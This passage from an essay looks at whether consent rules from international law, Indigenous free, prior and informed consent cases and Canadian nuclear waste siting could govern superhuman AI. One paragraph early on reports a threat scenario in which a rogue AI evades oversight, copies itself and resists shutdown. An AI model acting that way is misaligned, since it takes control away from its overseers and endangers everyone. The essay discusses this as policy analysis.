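# Prior informed consent and the global risks of superhuman AI

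## Consent rules, and risks that fall on everyone

A consent regime is a set of rules that legally bars an activity until a named party has been given the relevant information and agrees to it. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement before operating, and a company that wants to ship hazardous waste abroad needs the agreement of the receiving country's government. Some critics now want a similar rule for superhuman AI, which many sources call "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A few companies in a few countries are trying to build it, but its risks fall on everyone. Could the law require these companies to ask everyone for consent first, and what would that involve?

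Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, writes in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026) that companies are building this technology "without the permission or consent of the people". Torres recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, spoke of a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board, and says this never happened. Torres also expects that the public would say no if asked, but the evidence for this is weaker. It includes a 2026 Pew survey in which half of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That result covers only one country and doesn't show how people would vote on superhuman AI.

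Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, makes a similar demand on national security grounds. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Browne wants governments to prohibit superhuman AI until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public consents. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which he signed, takes the same position.

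### Why the danger would not stop at a border

The main fears are misuse and loss of control. Someone could use a very capable system to make a biological or chemical weapon, or to cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack. The people running a system could also lose control of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a scenario in which a rogue system evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown, perhaps after helping to build stronger versions of itself faster than humans can understand them.

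Both dangers are much the same wherever the system was built. An epidemic spreads through human contact, and a program that can copy itself over the internet can run on computers in any country. A state could ban superhuman AI at home, import none of it, and still suffer the full harm. Browne says that Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models only with the companies' cooperation, could not protect the country from a system developed elsewhere. He therefore proposes a British ban, followed by a coalition of states to make it global.

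Risks of this sort are globally borne, meaning that everyone is exposed wherever the activity takes place and nobody can escape by refusing an import. Many other AI harms fall on a particular group, as when a faulty hiring program hurts the people who apply for the job. Governments have mostly regulated AI inside their own territory. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that this focus obscures the harms that cross borders, and proposes to fill the gap with compensation and insurance after the event. But compensation is of little use for a harm that few people survive, which is one reason to look at rules that apply beforehand.

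Nobody has a scientific way to work out how likely these risks are. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, puts the odds at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone giving such numbers is making a wild guess. Individual figures also change when people repeat them. Torres writes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that AI kills everyone, while Axios reports that he gives a 10% to 25% chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which need not mean extinction.

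The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a May and June 2026 survey that asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical work. The 10% estimate is the relevant one for superhuman AI, which belongs to the rapid scenario.

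*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts, with more alarming results but a much lower bar for catastrophe. The experts thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 listed risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, but a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count. More relevant to consent, they judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers, governments and standards bodies. Consent rules exist for situations like this, where the people who would be harmed are largely not the ones making the decisions.

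### From the patient to the state

Informed consent began as a rule about one person's body. In 1947, the American judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg made voluntary consent the first condition of any experiment on a human being. Over the following decades, American courts applied the idea to ordinary medical care, so that patients who know the risks may accept or refuse treatment.

From the 1980s onwards, governments and campaigners extended the idea to whole peoples and states. Indigenous rights law developed a standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), under which a people should give its agreement without coercion, in advance and with full information. Under prior informed consent (PIC), the version for trade in dangerous goods, an importing state uses information it receives beforehand to decide whether to accept hazardous waste or certain listed chemicals. Advance informed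 agreement (AIA) is the equivalent for living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds, intended for release into the environment.

As consent rules spread beyond medicine, the person consenting was not always the person bearing the risk. Hospital patients sign for themselves. A people has to decide through leaders or a vote, and some of its members will disagree with the result. When a government accepts a cargo of waste, an official signs for residents near the dump who may never have heard of it. Any consent rule for superhuman AI would be an extreme case, with somebody signing on behalf of an enormous number of others.

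### Information, consultation, consent and veto

People often use these four words as if they meant the same thing. Suppose a company wants to build a fireworks factory next to a village. If the law gives the villagers only a right to information, the company must tell them what it will store and how large an explosion could be, and then it may build.

Consultation goes further by requiring the company or the licensing authority to inform the villagers and listen to them in good faith, but one of those two still makes the final decision. The villagers may get thicker walls or a different access road as a result. If the law requires consent, the company cannot build until the village council agrees, so the council can ask for much larger concessions.

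A veto is a refusal that legally stops the activity, whatever the reasons for refusing. A right of consent usually includes a veto, but a legislature can separate the two. It could require the company to obtain the council's agreement but let a court override a refusal it finds unreasonable. The village would then have a right of consent without a veto. The law also has to settle what happens if the council doesn't answer. Under tacit consent, a council that misses the deadline counts as having agreed, which can matter a great deal to a village with no engineer to read the plans.

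Real consent regimes differ in who consents, what they must be told, and what a refusal does. Deciding who consents is awkward even for the fireworks factory, and the decision can settle the outcome before anyone has studied the danger. The council might say yes for the sake of the jobs while the six households nearest the fence say no, and a regional government might care about neither.

### The default between states: Lake Lanoux

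Neighbouring states face the fireworks problem on a larger scale, and international law does not normally require the threatened neighbour's consent. The classic authority is *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), an arbitral award on a hydroelectric scheme in the Pyrenees.

The lake lies wholly in France. Its water runs into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain and irrigates farmland there. France planned to dam the lake, raising its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and to divert its water to the River Ariège to generate electricity. A tunnel would return an equal quantity to the Carol upstream of the Spanish users. Spain objected that an 1866 treaty and general international law forbade the works without its prior agreement.

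At the hearing, Spain objected that France would gain the physical means to cut the flow, and that this alone upset the equality between the two countries. By then Spain was not claiming that it would lose water. The arbitrators found no rule against a state putting itself in a position to do a neighbour serious injury. They observed that "the growing ascendancy of man over the forces and the secrets of nature" had given states many instruments they could use to break their promises, but that the risk of misuse had "so far" not meant that states needed permission to possess them from the states they might threaten.

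The tribunal considered what would happen if prior agreement were required and the two sides never agreed. The state with jurisdiction would lose its right to act through the "unconditional and arbitrary opposition of another State". The arbitrators called this a veto, and said it limited sovereignty so severely that they would accept it only on clear and convincing evidence. The evidence was against such a requirement, since the states negotiating a 1923 convention on hydraulic power had struck compulsory agreement from its first draft. Nor could Spain derive a right of consent from the 1866 duty to give notice, because a separate duty to tell Spain about the works would have been unnecessary if France already needed its agreement.

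France still had to negotiate in good faith, and it could not rely on its own assurance that the works were harmless. Good faith ruled out breaking off talks without justification or systematically refusing to consider Spain's proposals. As the tribunal put it, "France is entitled to exercise her rights; she cannot ignore Spanish interests." These duties, or at least the long argument over them, seem to have had some effect. France initially offered money but no return of water. It later offered to return some of the water, and then all of it. It also added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres, and in 1956 offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation. Spain still refused, because it rejected any diversion. The tribunal held that France could build without Spain's agreement, and the two governments later settled terms in the 1958 *Agreement Between the Government of the French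 Republic and the Spanish Government*.

The arbitrators' reasons for not worrying about misuse may not fully carry over to superhuman AI. France had pledged to leave the flow intact, the law does not presume bad faith, and cutting off the Carol would have dried out some of France's own fields and invited reprisals. These reasons all concern a government that might choose to do harm, but a developer could make a sincere pledge and still break it by losing control of its system. The tribunal also noted that Spain had not clearly alleged an abnormal risk, so it did not have to decide what a neighbour may demand when there is one.

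### The 2001 articles on transboundary harm

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) turn the same approach into a general procedure. (The Commission is the United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law.) If a risk assessment shows a risk of significant harm to another state, the state of origin must notify that state, send it the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity.

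Either side can then call for consultations. The states try to balance their interests, weighing factors such as the size of the risk, the value of the activity and the cost of making it safer. If they fail to agree, the state of origin may go ahead but must take the other's interests into account. The Commission explained that any other rule would "in effect, create a right of veto". A state that received no notice but has reasonable grounds for alarm can demand the same consultations, and can ask for the activity to be suspended "for a reasonable period" during the talks.

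Under this procedure, nobody outside the state of origin consents. The state of origin must give the threatened state the assessment and the data behind it. A refusal by the threatened state leads to some delay, a hearing and perhaps safer engineering.

The articles apply to a low probability of disastrous harm as well as to a high probability of lesser harm, so superhuman AI would meet this condition if the experts are right to put the risk at a few per cent. It is harder to show that the harm would come from the activity's "physical consequences", as the articles also require. The Commission meant this requirement to exclude harm from economic and social policy, so job losses abroad would not count. It gave the example of a weapons stockpile. Storing weapons does not entail that anyone will use them in war, but explosives carry an inherent risk of accident. By that logic, loss of control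 fits the articles better than misuse does, because it is a kind of accident. Whether running software has the "physical quality" that the Commission had in mind is debatable, and a government that did not want to notify anyone would argue that it does not.

A government that did accept the duty would have to notify every other state and hear their objections, but could then let the work proceed. These requirements are not binding as a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that the UN General Assembly "took note" of the articles, and the UN's page on the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no treaty based on them.

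Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law already requires states to regulate AI's extinction risk now. They say the right to life obliges states to protect people, and the precautionary principle forbids waiting for scientific certainty when the harm could be irreversible. They concede that lawyers still dispute the exact content of that principle. If they are right, a government must act to reduce the danger, but it could do so by licensing its own companies, without seeking consent from anyone abroad.

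A duty to obtain agreement therefore has to come from a more specific rule. The Arbitral Tribunal held that between France and Spain it could come only from a treaty. States have since written such treaties for hazardous waste, certain chemicals and living modified organisms, each as an exception to the default. Indigenous rights law makes an exception within a country's borders, where the government that should seek consent may itself want the project built.

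## Indigenous peoples' right to free, prior and informed consent

A government that licenses a mine on Indigenous land often collects royalties from it. Two international texts give the people who live there a say in such decisions. The International Labour Organization's *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Convention* (1989), known as Convention 169, is a treaty that binds the states that have ratified it, about two dozen in all, many of them in Latin America. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples has far wider support. The General Assembly adopted it in September 2007 by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the four opponents (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) later endorsed it.

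The Declaration is a resolution, so it does not bind states as a treaty would. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples argues in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018) that this matters less than it seems, because the Declaration creates no new rights and only applies to Indigenous peoples the rights that states have already accepted in binding treaties. The Mechanism advises the UN Human Rights Council, and governments are free to disagree with it.

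The two texts ask for different things in different situations:

| Article | What it covers | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 169, Art. 6 | Laws and administrative decisions that may directly affect a people | Consult in good faith, aiming for agreement or consent |
| Convention 169, Art. 7 | Development plans | Let the people take part in planning, and study the likely effects with them |
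| Convention 169, Art. 15 | State-owned minerals and other resources on a people's land | Consult before allowing exploration or extraction, share benefits where possible, compensate for damage |
| Convention 169, Art. 16 | Relocation | Obtain consent or, failing that, follow a legal procedure in which the people has representation |
| Declaration, Art. 10 | Relocation | Obtain consent |
| Declaration, Art. 19 | Laws and administrative measures | Consult in order to obtain consent |
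| Declaration, Art. 28 | Land already taken, used or damaged without consent | Return the land or give fair compensation |
| Declaration, Art. 29 | Hazardous materials on a people's land | Make sure that nobody stores or dumps them there without consent |
| Declaration, Art. 32 | Projects affecting land or resources | Consult in order to obtain consent before approving the project |

The Declaration requires consent outright before relocation and, under Article 29, before anyone stores or dumps hazardous materials. Convention 169 requires it only for relocation, and even then a state that cannot get agreement may move people after a procedure such as a public inquiry. For ordinary laws, mines and dams, both texts oblige the state to consult the people affected with the aim of getting their consent, but neither specifies what happens if they still refuse. Article 29 is the closest to the subject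 of dangerous technology, because the hazard itself triggers the consent requirement, however small the project.

### What "free, prior and informed" demands

The Expert Mechanism has given the fullest account of what "free", "prior" and "informed" mean. For consent to be free, nobody may threaten, manipulate or harass the people deciding, and they must not lose services they already receive because of the process. Consent is not free, for example, if a company makes a clinic conditional on agreement. The people should also help design the consultation, including its timetable and location, and should be able to withdraw from it.

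"Prior" means that consent must be sought before any decision that would allow the proposal to go ahead. It is too late to start seeking consent once the government has signed the concession or engineers have settled details that the people might want changed. The people also need enough time to understand the material and decide in their own way, which may involve assemblies in many scattered villages.

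The information must cover the size, pace and reversibility of the project, the reasons for it, the area affected, the money on offer and all the potential harm. The state has to provide it in a language and form that people understand, and should help pay for independent technical advice. A mining company can usually meet these requirements, because other mines of the same kind exist. The developer of a new kind of AI system could describe its plans but would struggle to say how reversible the project is.

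Consent must be stated explicitly, normally in a signed document, and silence may even count as refusal. For example, when a people in the Amazon avoids all contact with outsiders, the Expert Mechanism treats this as a possible refusal and wants the state to keep projects off that people's territory. A general statement of agreement does not cover later phases that it doesn't mention. Consent is also not permanent, so the parties should set dates for reviewing and renewing it.

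### Who speaks for a people

The right belongs to the people as a whole, so an individual member can neither exercise it nor sell it. States must deal with the institutions that the people has chosen. This is fairly simple where a recognised assembly meets regularly, but much harder where colonial governments broke up the old institutions, or where half the population now lives in cities and two organisations both claim to represent it. The Expert Mechanism says that the state may then have to help rebuild the people's capacity to represent itself, which is awkward because the state is also the party seeking consent.

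It advises each people to settle at the start how it will decide and how much support will count as consent. Some peoples have written these rules down in advance. The Wajãpi in Brazil have a consultation protocol that state and federal authorities used when a non-Indigenous settlement next to Wajãpi land was due to expand.

Members of an Indigenous people who disagree are supposed to resolve the dispute under their own laws and customs. The Expert Mechanism also wants women, young people and people with disabilities to be represented, and acknowledges that men dominate some Indigenous institutions. It encourages the institutions to include these groups but gives outsiders no power to require it, so a group ignored by its own leaders may get little help from the right to consent. But a state that overrode the leaders on that group's behalf would be choosing who speaks for the people.

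### Saramaka v. Suriname

The most important judgment on when consent is necessary was made by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights in 2007. It concerns the Saramaka, a people of about 30,000 in the forests of Suriname. They descend from Africans who escaped slavery and set up their own communities inland. They have twelve clans, each with its captains, under a paramount leader called the Gaa'man. The Saramaka are not indigenous to the region, but the court gave them the same protection as indigenous peoples because they are a tribal people, with their own customs and a close tie to an ancestral territory.

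Surinamese law treated the forest as state property that the Saramaka merely had permission to use. Between 1997 and 2004 the government issued at least four logging concessions and several small gold-mining concessions there. The loggers built poor bridges that blocked creeks, flooding farmland and depriving villages of drinking water. A district commissioner testified that he consulted the Saramaka only if an area contained sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. He knew of none in the logging areas, so he had thought consultation unnecessary.

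Suriname tried to get the case dismissed by arguing that the complainants, twelve captains and an association of Saramaka authorities, lacked the Gaa'man's authorisation to speak for the Saramaka. The Court held that any group of persons may bring a petition, and that the Saramaka should decide by their own customs which members may assert their communal rights. It also held that the people still had standing even though some members had moved to the capital.

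Suriname has not ratified Convention 169, so the Court relied on the right to property in the American Convention on Human Rights. It held that this right protects land a people owns in common and the natural resources it has traditionally used and needs to survive. A state may still restrict the right by law, for a legitimate purpose and no more than necessary, as long as it does not endanger the group's survival as a people. To stay within those limits, Suriname had to let the Saramaka participate effectively in decisions about concessions, give them a reasonable share of the benefits, and have independent experts assess the environmental and social impact beforehand, but it had done none of these things.

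The Inter-American Court also required the state to obtain the Saramaka's free, prior and informed consent for major plans that may have "a profound impact" on their property rights over a large part of their territory. In a 2008 interpretation of its judgment, the Court restated the threshold as large-scale projects that "could affect the integrity" of the people's lands and resources, which seems easier to meet. Neither version gives an area or any other figure, so in practice the government first judges whether its own project is big enough to need consent.

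The Court noted that no large-scale mining had yet taken place, and it ruled against the existing concessions because the ordinary safeguards were missing. The case is therefore strong authority that some projects need consent, but the Court did not have to decide what happens when a people refuses and the state insists.

The Court ordered Suriname to mark out the territory and give the Saramaka collective title within three years. Until it did so, the state could not allow anything that affected the value or use of the land without the Saramaka's consent. This rule was stricter than the one for large projects because it covered small ones too. Suriname also had to add to its laws the right to consultation and, where necessary, consent. It had to pay $75,000 for the timber and the damage, and put another $600,000 into a community development fund. The judges told the government to review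 the existing concessions but did not cancel them.

### Sarayaku v. Ecuador

The Kichwa people of Sarayaku, unlike the Saramaka, had a chance to refuse and did. *Case of the Kichwa Indigenous People of Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012) records in unusual detail how an oil company tried to get around their refusal.

About 1,200 people live in Sarayaku, two or three days by river from the town of Puyo in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1992 the state granted the communities along the river, including Sarayaku, title to a large area. In 1996 the state oil company signed a contract with a consortium that included the firm CGC to explore for oil in a block of 200,000 hectares, 65% of which belonged to Sarayaku. Another company drew up the environmental plan without the Sarayaku's participation, and a government ministry approved it in 1997.

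CGC then sought consent by paying individuals to recruit others in favour of the survey and sending a medical team to the villages. Residents had to sign a list to see a doctor, and the list was later turned into a letter apparently asking the company to carry on. In May 2000 the company's representative offered 500 jobs and $60,000 for development works. Sarayaku's general assembly rejected the offer a month later with the representative present, although some neighbouring communities signed agreements. The company next hired a team of sociologists and anthropologists to handle community relations. According to members of Sarayaku, this team tried to divide the communities and discredit their leaders, and created a rival "Community of Independents of Sarayaku" to sign a deal.

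In late 2002 CGC entered the territory anyway, sometimes with soldiers for protection. It loaded 467 holes with about 1,433 kilograms of explosives for a seismic survey, cleared seven helicopter landing sites, and destroyed water sources and at least one important spiritual site. The Sarayaku halted work and schooling for four to six months to guard the edges of their territory from six camps in the jungle. The company suspended the survey in February 2003, and the state ended the contract by mutual agreement in 2010.

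Ecuador admitted responsibility when a delegation from the Inter-American Court visited Sarayaku in April 2012. The Court found violations of the rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity, and held that the buried explosives had gravely endangered residents' lives. It called consultation a general principle of international law, which suggests that the duty also binds states that have not ratified Convention 169. The state must prove that it consulted properly, and it cannot delegate consultation to a company seeking to extract the oil. Good faith rules out corrupting leaders, setting up parallel ones, or making improper deals with individual community members.

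The remedy fell short of what the Sarayaku assembly had claimed for itself in 2000. Ecuador had to remove the explosives with the people's involvement, change its laws, train its officials, and consult the Sarayaku before any future project that might affect their land. The official summary of this order uses the word "consultation", but it also refers to international standards, which after Saramaka could include consent for a large project. ESCR-Net's *Pueblo Indígena Kichwa de Sarayaku vs. Ecuador* reports compensation of $90,000 for material damage and $1.25 million for other harm. By the time of the judgment, the state had removed no more than 17 kilograms of the explosives.

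### How often consultation ends in a refusal

Sarayaku is only one case, and people usually bring lawsuits about the worst ones. Indigenous peoples have also complained to the Expert Mechanism about "manufactured" consent, exhaustion from repeated consultations, and consultation laws that governments wrote without consulting them. These complaints came from submissions and a seminar, so they identify problems but don't establish how common they are.

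In Colombia, where the Constitutional Court made consultation compulsory, one submission counted about 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. A second said that Indigenous peoples had opposed the project in three cases out of ten, and the national human rights institution said that 95% of projects reached a "favourable" outcome. The Expert Mechanism repeats these numbers without explaining how they were collected or for whom the outcomes were favourable. If they describe the same cases, at least five-sixths of the opposed projects still ended favourably. Perhaps developers changed their plans and won people over, or perhaps the opposition made no difference. To find out which, researchers would have to ask the communities what they thought they could refuse.

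Canada has the same problem on a larger scale. First Nations signed benefit agreements for 198 mining projects between 1975 and 2015, but the Expert Mechanism notes that some signed because they believed they couldn't stop an unwanted mine and might as well be paid for it. An agreement signed for that reason is poor evidence of whether the community wanted the project.

Companies have some reason to take refusals seriously. In 2014 the campaign group First Peoples Worldwide rated 89% of the projects it assessed as having a medium or high risk of community opposition or rights violations. A blockade can be expensive, since a work stoppage costs an extractive company more than $1 million a day by some estimates that the Expert Mechanism cites. Sarayaku's camps may have done more than its assembly vote to stop the survey.

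### Whether the right includes a veto

Opponents of a veto can cite the Declaration's wording. Article 10 forbids relocation without consent, whereas Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult "in order to obtain" it. If the drafters had wanted a veto over every mine, they could have repeated the wording of Article 10. Article 46 also allows states to limit the Declaration's rights in some circumstances, and the Inter-American Court held in Saramaka that communal property rights are not absolute. Suriname itself voted for the Declaration, and its representative said at the time that the level of consultation would depend on the circumstances.

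There is also a political argument against letting a community refuse a project for any reason. Millions of Ecuadorians might benefit from oil revenue or a new power line. With that power, Sarayaku's 1,200 inhabitants could block something the whole country needs, or hold out for an enormous payment. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators had a similar worry about giving one state power over another's dam.

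Supporters think this starts from the wrong assumption about who owns the land. Indigenous peoples say they owned it before the state existed, and a farmer who refuses to sell a field isn't usually accused of vetoing the buyer's plans. If the people being consulted can't refuse, the other side also has little reason to offer them anything, particularly when the government doing the consulting wants the royalties. And some losses can't be compensated. A people that loses its whole territory may cease to exist as a people, so it makes little sense to weigh that loss against revenue. Colombia's Constitutional Court accepts much of this and requires consent for displacement, toxic waste and projects that threaten a group's existence.

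The Expert Mechanism's position comes fairly close to a veto, though it dislikes the word and says that arguing about it undermines the concept of free, prior and informed consent. It wants consent for any project likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's life or land. A state that goes ahead after a refusal must show that doing so is necessary and proportionate for human rights purposes, and commercial gain does not count. A court should be able to review the decision. Canada's Supreme Court has also allowed governments to override a refusal only on strict conditions.

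The Declaration, which is not binding, contains a veto over relocation and hazardous materials. For large projects, the better reading is that a people can refuse and the state can override the refusal only by proving an exceptional case. This partly answers the political objection, since a government with a truly pressing need could still build. But this reading depends heavily on the courts. In a Norwegian case that the Expert Mechanism criticises, the Supreme Court cited the Sami Parliament's participation to support a state decision even though the Parliament had not consented. If judges use participation in this way, a people might do better to refuse to take part.

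### What the right rests on

The Expert Mechanism bases the right first on self-determination, the principle under which colonised nations claimed independence. A people with the right to determine its own future must be able to accept or refuse plans that would change that future. Colonial powers sometimes agreed to consent requirements, as in the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Sioux and an 1876 treaty between the Cree and the British Crown.

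Indigenous peoples' right to consent also rests on their rights to land. Albert Barume, the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples, writes in a report quoted by Grist that these land rights "do not originate from state authority or recognition". They come from ownership and use that began before colonisation, so a state-issued title only records a right the people already had. This explains why the Saramaka could win against a country whose constitution gave all natural resources to the state.

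The right is also a response to colonial powers taking Indigenous land, which they justified with racial theories that the inhabitants were too inferior to own it. In 1997 the UN committee on racial discrimination called on states to make no decisions directly relating to Indigenous peoples' rights without their informed consent, and to return land taken without it. Requiring consent protects these peoples against majorities and governments that have ignored them before.

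### What Indigenous bodies ask for on AI

Indigenous organisations have already invoked the right against AI companies, mainly over data. At a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus' *EMRIP19* (2026) objected that others were scraping languages, oral histories, knowledge and faces without free, prior and informed consent. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, in a study for the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, calls this "digital extractivism". ICT's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge* reports her warning that generative AI systems take medicinal knowledge, stories and cultural motifs from the internet and turn them into commodities. The Expert Mechanism's draft study, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), covers consent to the use of data and also discusses AI.

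Existing law gives these claims a fairly good basis. Article 11 of the Declaration provides for redress when cultural and intellectual property is taken without consent. The Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on genetic resources, requires the holders' consent or approval for access to traditional knowledge associated with those resources. Requiring consent for AI training would extend this rule from people who collect knowledge about medicinal plants to AI developers, although tracing one people's stories in a huge dataset would be much harder than tracing a plant sample.

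The other demands concern land and participation. Mongabay's *AI is a double-edged sword for Indigenous stewardship, say U.N. experts* (2026) reports that experts at the 2026 Permanent Forum wanted governments to prevent land-grabbing, water exploitation and mining for data centres. A year earlier, according to UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*, the Forum recommended including Indigenous Peoples in the development and governance of AI. That recommendation could cover catastrophic risk, but it is a request for participation, not consent. These bodies demand consent only over something that belongs to a particular people.

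### Whether everyone exposed to AI could claim the same right

The best argument for extending the right is the severity of the risk. The Inter-American Court sets a higher threshold for projects with a greater impact, and the Colombian court requires consent when a group's existence is at stake. A superhuman AI that might kill everyone would threaten every group's existence. It would be strange if a village could refuse a toxic waste dump but nobody outside the developer's government could refuse such a system.

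But in these cases severity only affects how much say a people gets after it has shown that it holds the right. The Saramaka first had to show that they were a distinct people with a territory. Humanity as a whole has no comparable claim to the land where a developer puts its computers. It also has no shared history of dispossession by AI companies, though some peoples whose data the companies took might say that such a history has begun.

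The argument from self-determination transfers better to superhuman AI. International human rights treaties grant self-determination to all peoples, and losing control of a superhuman system could end any people's power to decide its future. However, most peoples exercise that power through a state, so this argument leads towards consent by governments, and a government might favour building the system. It also leaves open who would decide for the world as a whole, which has no assembly like Sarayaku's.

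Extending this right to whole populations could also weaken it for Indigenous peoples. About 500 million people, roughly 6% of the world's population, are Indigenous, and they would lose almost any global vote in which they disagreed with the rest. If a worldwide or national majority could give "free, prior and informed consent", a government might cite that vote as the consent of every people within its borders. The right exists largely to prevent this. The Expert Mechanism already warns states not to confuse consultation with ordinary public hearings, and a looser use of the term would make that confusion more likely.

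A consent rule for AI would therefore be better based on other grounds, such as the right to life, and given a different name. It could still copy the procedure. Asking for consent before the design is settled, banning payments for signatures, paying for independent advice and seeking new consent at each phase would all make sense for a danger unrelated to land.

Indigenous peoples would keep their own right alongside any such rule, and could use it as the Saami Council did when it objected to a geoengineering test in northern Sweden. If a company wanted to build a data centre on a people's territory, Article 32 would apply, and the people might keep the building out. But the company could build it elsewhere and train the same model, which would expose the people to the same risk.

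## Two nuclear waste decisions in Canada

Canada plans to bury nuclear waste at two places in Ontario. In the north-west, the search for a site for used reactor fuel started with a promise to build only where people agreed. At Chalk River, beside the Ottawa River, the national regulator approved a disposal mound for less radioactive waste in 2024, although Kebaowek First Nation, an Indigenous community, objected. The country and the regulator are the same in both cases, which makes it easier to see why a refusal would have counted at the first site but not at the second.

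### The search for a willing host

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a nonprofit that Canada's nuclear companies set up and fund, plans to bury the fuel in a deep geological repository, hundreds of metres down in stable rock.

In 2010 the NWMO invited communities to volunteer as possible sites, instead of picking a site and then defending it. A council could ask for a briefing and a first check of the local geology without committing itself, and 22 communities expressed interest. The NWMO then studied them in stages, dropping places where the rock or the local politics looked unpromising. It gave communities money for independent advice and for local committees that held public meetings. Any community could withdraw before signing a final agreement.

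Two sites remained by about the end of 2019. One was near South Bruce, a farming municipality in southern Ontario, and the other was a mass of granite between the small town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation. Ignace signed a hosting agreement in March 2024, so its residents knew the terms when they voted that spring. About 77% of those who voted were in favour, and the council declared the town willing to host in July. Wabigoon Lake's members voted yes in November, and the NWMO chose the site later that month. The First Nation's leaders said the vote allowed detailed study of the site but did not approve construction, which they would judge later under their own assessment process. This is close to the phase-by-phase consent that the UN's Expert Mechanism recommends.

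The NWMO had promised not to build there if either community said no. It could then have turned to South Bruce, where 51% of voters had just said yes. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes that area, had not yet decided. If South Bruce had not worked out either, the NWMO would have had to restart its search. Meanwhile the fuel would have stayed at the reactors, in pools and containers that operators can maintain for decades.

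An earlier decision gave some reason to believe the promise. Ontario Power Generation, the largest of the companies behind the NWMO, had wanted to bury a less radioactive kind of waste near Lake Huron and had told the Saugeen Ojibway Nation that it would not build without the Nation's support. In January 2020 the Nation's members voted against the plan by 1,058 to 170. The company dropped the site, despite more than a decade of work and a favourable environmental review.

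### Payments, and a city without an agreement

The host communities have gained financially from agreeing. According to nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), Ignace announced in May 2026 that it had received a lump sum of C$10 million (about $7.1 million) under its agreement. Wabigoon Lake's members received individual payouts in March 2025 from a "milestone payment" to their government. The details of the First Nation's agreement aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much money depended on its consent.

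Paying a town to take waste that nobody else wants is reasonable, but a poor community may find it hard to turn down a large sum, and the offer can divide neighbours. Ignace differs from Sarayaku, where an oil company paid individuals to recruit supporters, because Ignace negotiated as a town and could withdraw without losing any services it already had.

The process also had to decide who counted as a host. Dryden, a small city about 20 kilometres from Wabigoon Lake, provides government services to the surrounding area. In its own assessments, the NWMO expects "significant socioeconomic effects" there, but Dryden has no hosting agreement. In October 2026 its council voted to ask the federal government not to list the repository as a "project of national interest", which would speed up the regulatory process. Mayor Jack Harrison complained that the NWMO had not adequately addressed the effects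 on the city, though Dryden did not say it opposed the repository itself.

The NWMO filed its initial project description with regulators in January 2026, and the government announced six months later that it was considering the listing. As of 21 October it had not decided. A spokesperson for the federal office in charge of major projects said a listing would lead to technical conditions to limit or offset the project's effects. That might get Dryden some help with its roads and clinics, but it would not let the city refuse the project.

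### Chalk River, where the waste already was

The Chalk River site has produced radioactive waste for about 75 years. Much of it is in storage that doesn't meet modern standards. In March 2017 Canadian Nuclear Laboratories, the company that runs the site for a federal corporation, applied to build a permanent facility there for up to a million cubic metres of low-level waste. The facility would look like a grassy hill 18 metres high, 1,100 metres from the Ottawa River. Its designers intend it to last 550 years and expect the radioactivity to fall to inconsequential levels in about 300 years.

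The Federal Court's *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories* (2025) recounts the history of the dispute. The site lies in the unceded traditional territory of the Algonquin people. The government took the land in the 1940s without consulting them, and nobody has been allowed to hunt or fish there since. Kebaowek is one of eleven recognised Algonquin nations, with about 1,100 members and a reserve roughly 150 kilometres away. Kebaowek's land claim is nearby but doesn't cover the site.

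Staff of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the regulator, told Kebaowek about the project in 2016. They worked mainly through a tribal council, wrongly assuming that it would handle consultation for all its member nations. Kebaowek asked for its own consultation agreement in 2019 and got one, with funding, in April 2022. By then the company's application was five years old, and the main public hearings were eight weeks away. Kebaowek complained that ten minutes was too short for its oral submission, and wanted some of the hearings to take place in its community. The regulator did extend the deadline for written evidence, eventually to May 2023.

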